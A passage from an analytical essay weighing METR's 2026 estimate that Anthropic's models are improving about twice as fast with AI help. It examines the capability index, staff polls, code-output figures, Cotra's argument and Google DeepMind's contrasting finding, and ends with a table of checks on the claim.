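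Up to June 2026, Epoch AI's public scores showed no second bend. This doesn't directly contradict METR's figures, because Epoch's scores cover every company and leave out unreleased models. If Anthropic's internal models are as good as METR's figures imply, the public scores should rise above their old trend as the company releases those models or their successors.

### Whether the gains reach beyond well-specified tasks

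METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and it lists the AECI's focus on easily checked work as another reason the estimate could be too high. OpenAI's records suggest this worry is reasonable, since its agents completed many more research tasks in October than in March but still struggled with research judgement.

The error could also go the other way. METR saw signs that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world impact. This can happen when a model becomes reliable enough that people can suddenly hand over a whole job they used to do with AI's help.

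Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, since August, Claude has led 26% of this work and taken part in over 90% of it. Reporting the two figures separately is useful, because taking part can mean very little. But neither figure measures the quality of the work, and the 26% could support a claim about speed only if compared with shares from earlier periods, counted in the same way.

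### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast, AI may not be the reason. METR guesses that a majority of the current acceleration is due to AI, perhaps about 80%, and stresses that this is very uncertain.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI's help, the pace would have been about 1.2. If AI had been the only change, it would have been about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The result varies a lot across METR's range.

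| Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI, if it caused half the increase | Speed-up from AI, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 times | 1.24 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 times | 1.72 times |
| 3 times | 2 times | 2.6 times |

Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model-based forecast had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The project responded by changing its forecasts. Someone who trusted the earlier model more than the project did could reasonably conclude that METR's estimate is somewhat too high.

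METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could therefore be the main reason progress is still fast without being the reason it sped up.

**Training compute.** METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This rules out the most obvious rival explanation, but other extra spending could still have contributed. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so it could afford more computing power for experiments, more staff and better data.

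A company may need to keep adding staff and computers just to hold its pace, so growth in these inputs doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. To explain a doubling of speed without AI's help, they would have to grow much faster than they did before October 2025. METR had the headcount data needed to examine part of this, but readers can't repeat the comparison.

**Staff estimates.** In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as they would be without AI. That was double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

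Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure in several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

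A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company may seem incompatible, but they needn't be. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on how efficiently the company uses it. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
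2. Researchers need experiments to find better methods. If their work and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the work they do, so they have to do 4 to 9 times as much.
3. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the gain has to keep growing, and she puts it at perhaps tenfold by now.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain in the polls. But the calculation could match many other numbers, because its result depends on how much weight labor gets relative to experiments. For a 2.5-fold speed-up in discovery, researchers have to do 6.25 times as much work if the two matter equally, 4.6 times as much if labor has 60% of the weight, and 21 times as much if it has 30%. The argument shows that a large gain for individuals can shrink to a modest one for the company,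 but not that the gain for individuals is about tenfold.

The parts that Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI, so outside readers can't check the 80% figure and have to treat it as expert opinion. METR was assessing AI as an assistant rather than an independent researcher. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

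The cause also matters for Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra, the policy applies the term "dramatic acceleration" when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions, but the company has said only that it may do so imminently.

I don't think the published numbers can settle this. The value 2 is well inside the confidence interval, and the policy's baseline is the fastest earlier period, while METR used an average. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models from July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

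### A different answer from Google DeepMind

If AI is speeding up research at one leading company, we might expect to see it at the others. In October 2026, three weeks before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that an internal index based on 92 tests rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterward. The second rate is about 1.3 times the first, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

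DeepMind had only about half a year of data from after April, and a short record often misses a real acceleration, so this result doesn't show that nothing changed. DeepMind's best estimate of 1.3 is also close to METR's 1.4 for all developers and at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The two companies' results differ less than the headlines "twice as fast" and "no significant acceleration" suggest.

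They seem to differ about causes. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's leading model at the time, scored above the trend, and DeepMind credited increased investment and computing power rather than help from AI. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. Staff handed 7.5% of proposed code changes entirely to an agent in April and 11.9% in September. DeepMind's conclusion also rests partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, so it has some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's polls.

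Google co-founder Sergey Brin sounded much more excited that same month. He said Google was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. Both accounts can be true, because AI can help build its successor without speeding up progress if each improvement also takes more work to find.

### The results of the checks

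| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim exact? | Passed | METR gives the measure, both periods, the company and a margin of error |
| Is the evidence a fair selection? | Impossible to tell | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Do released models show a faster rate? | Failed | One step at Mythos could explain their scores |
| Do unreleased models show it? | Passed, with few models | Three later models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 |
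| Did old and new models have equal budgets on each task? | Impossible to tell | Most of the tests are internal |
| Is an index point always worth the same? | Not established | The AECI shares the ECI's problems, and its newest scores are less certain |
| Does the trend bend upward? | Passed | The interval and all of METR's alternatives are above 1 |
| Is the size of the bend stable? | Failed | Different choices give 1.1 to 2.9 |
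| Does it hold for other companies? | Partly | All developers together give 1.4, and DeepMind's 1.3 isn't significant |
| Do the gains carry over to open-ended work? | Not established | METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks |
| Is AI the main cause? | Impossible to tell | METR's reasons for its estimate of 80% are not public |
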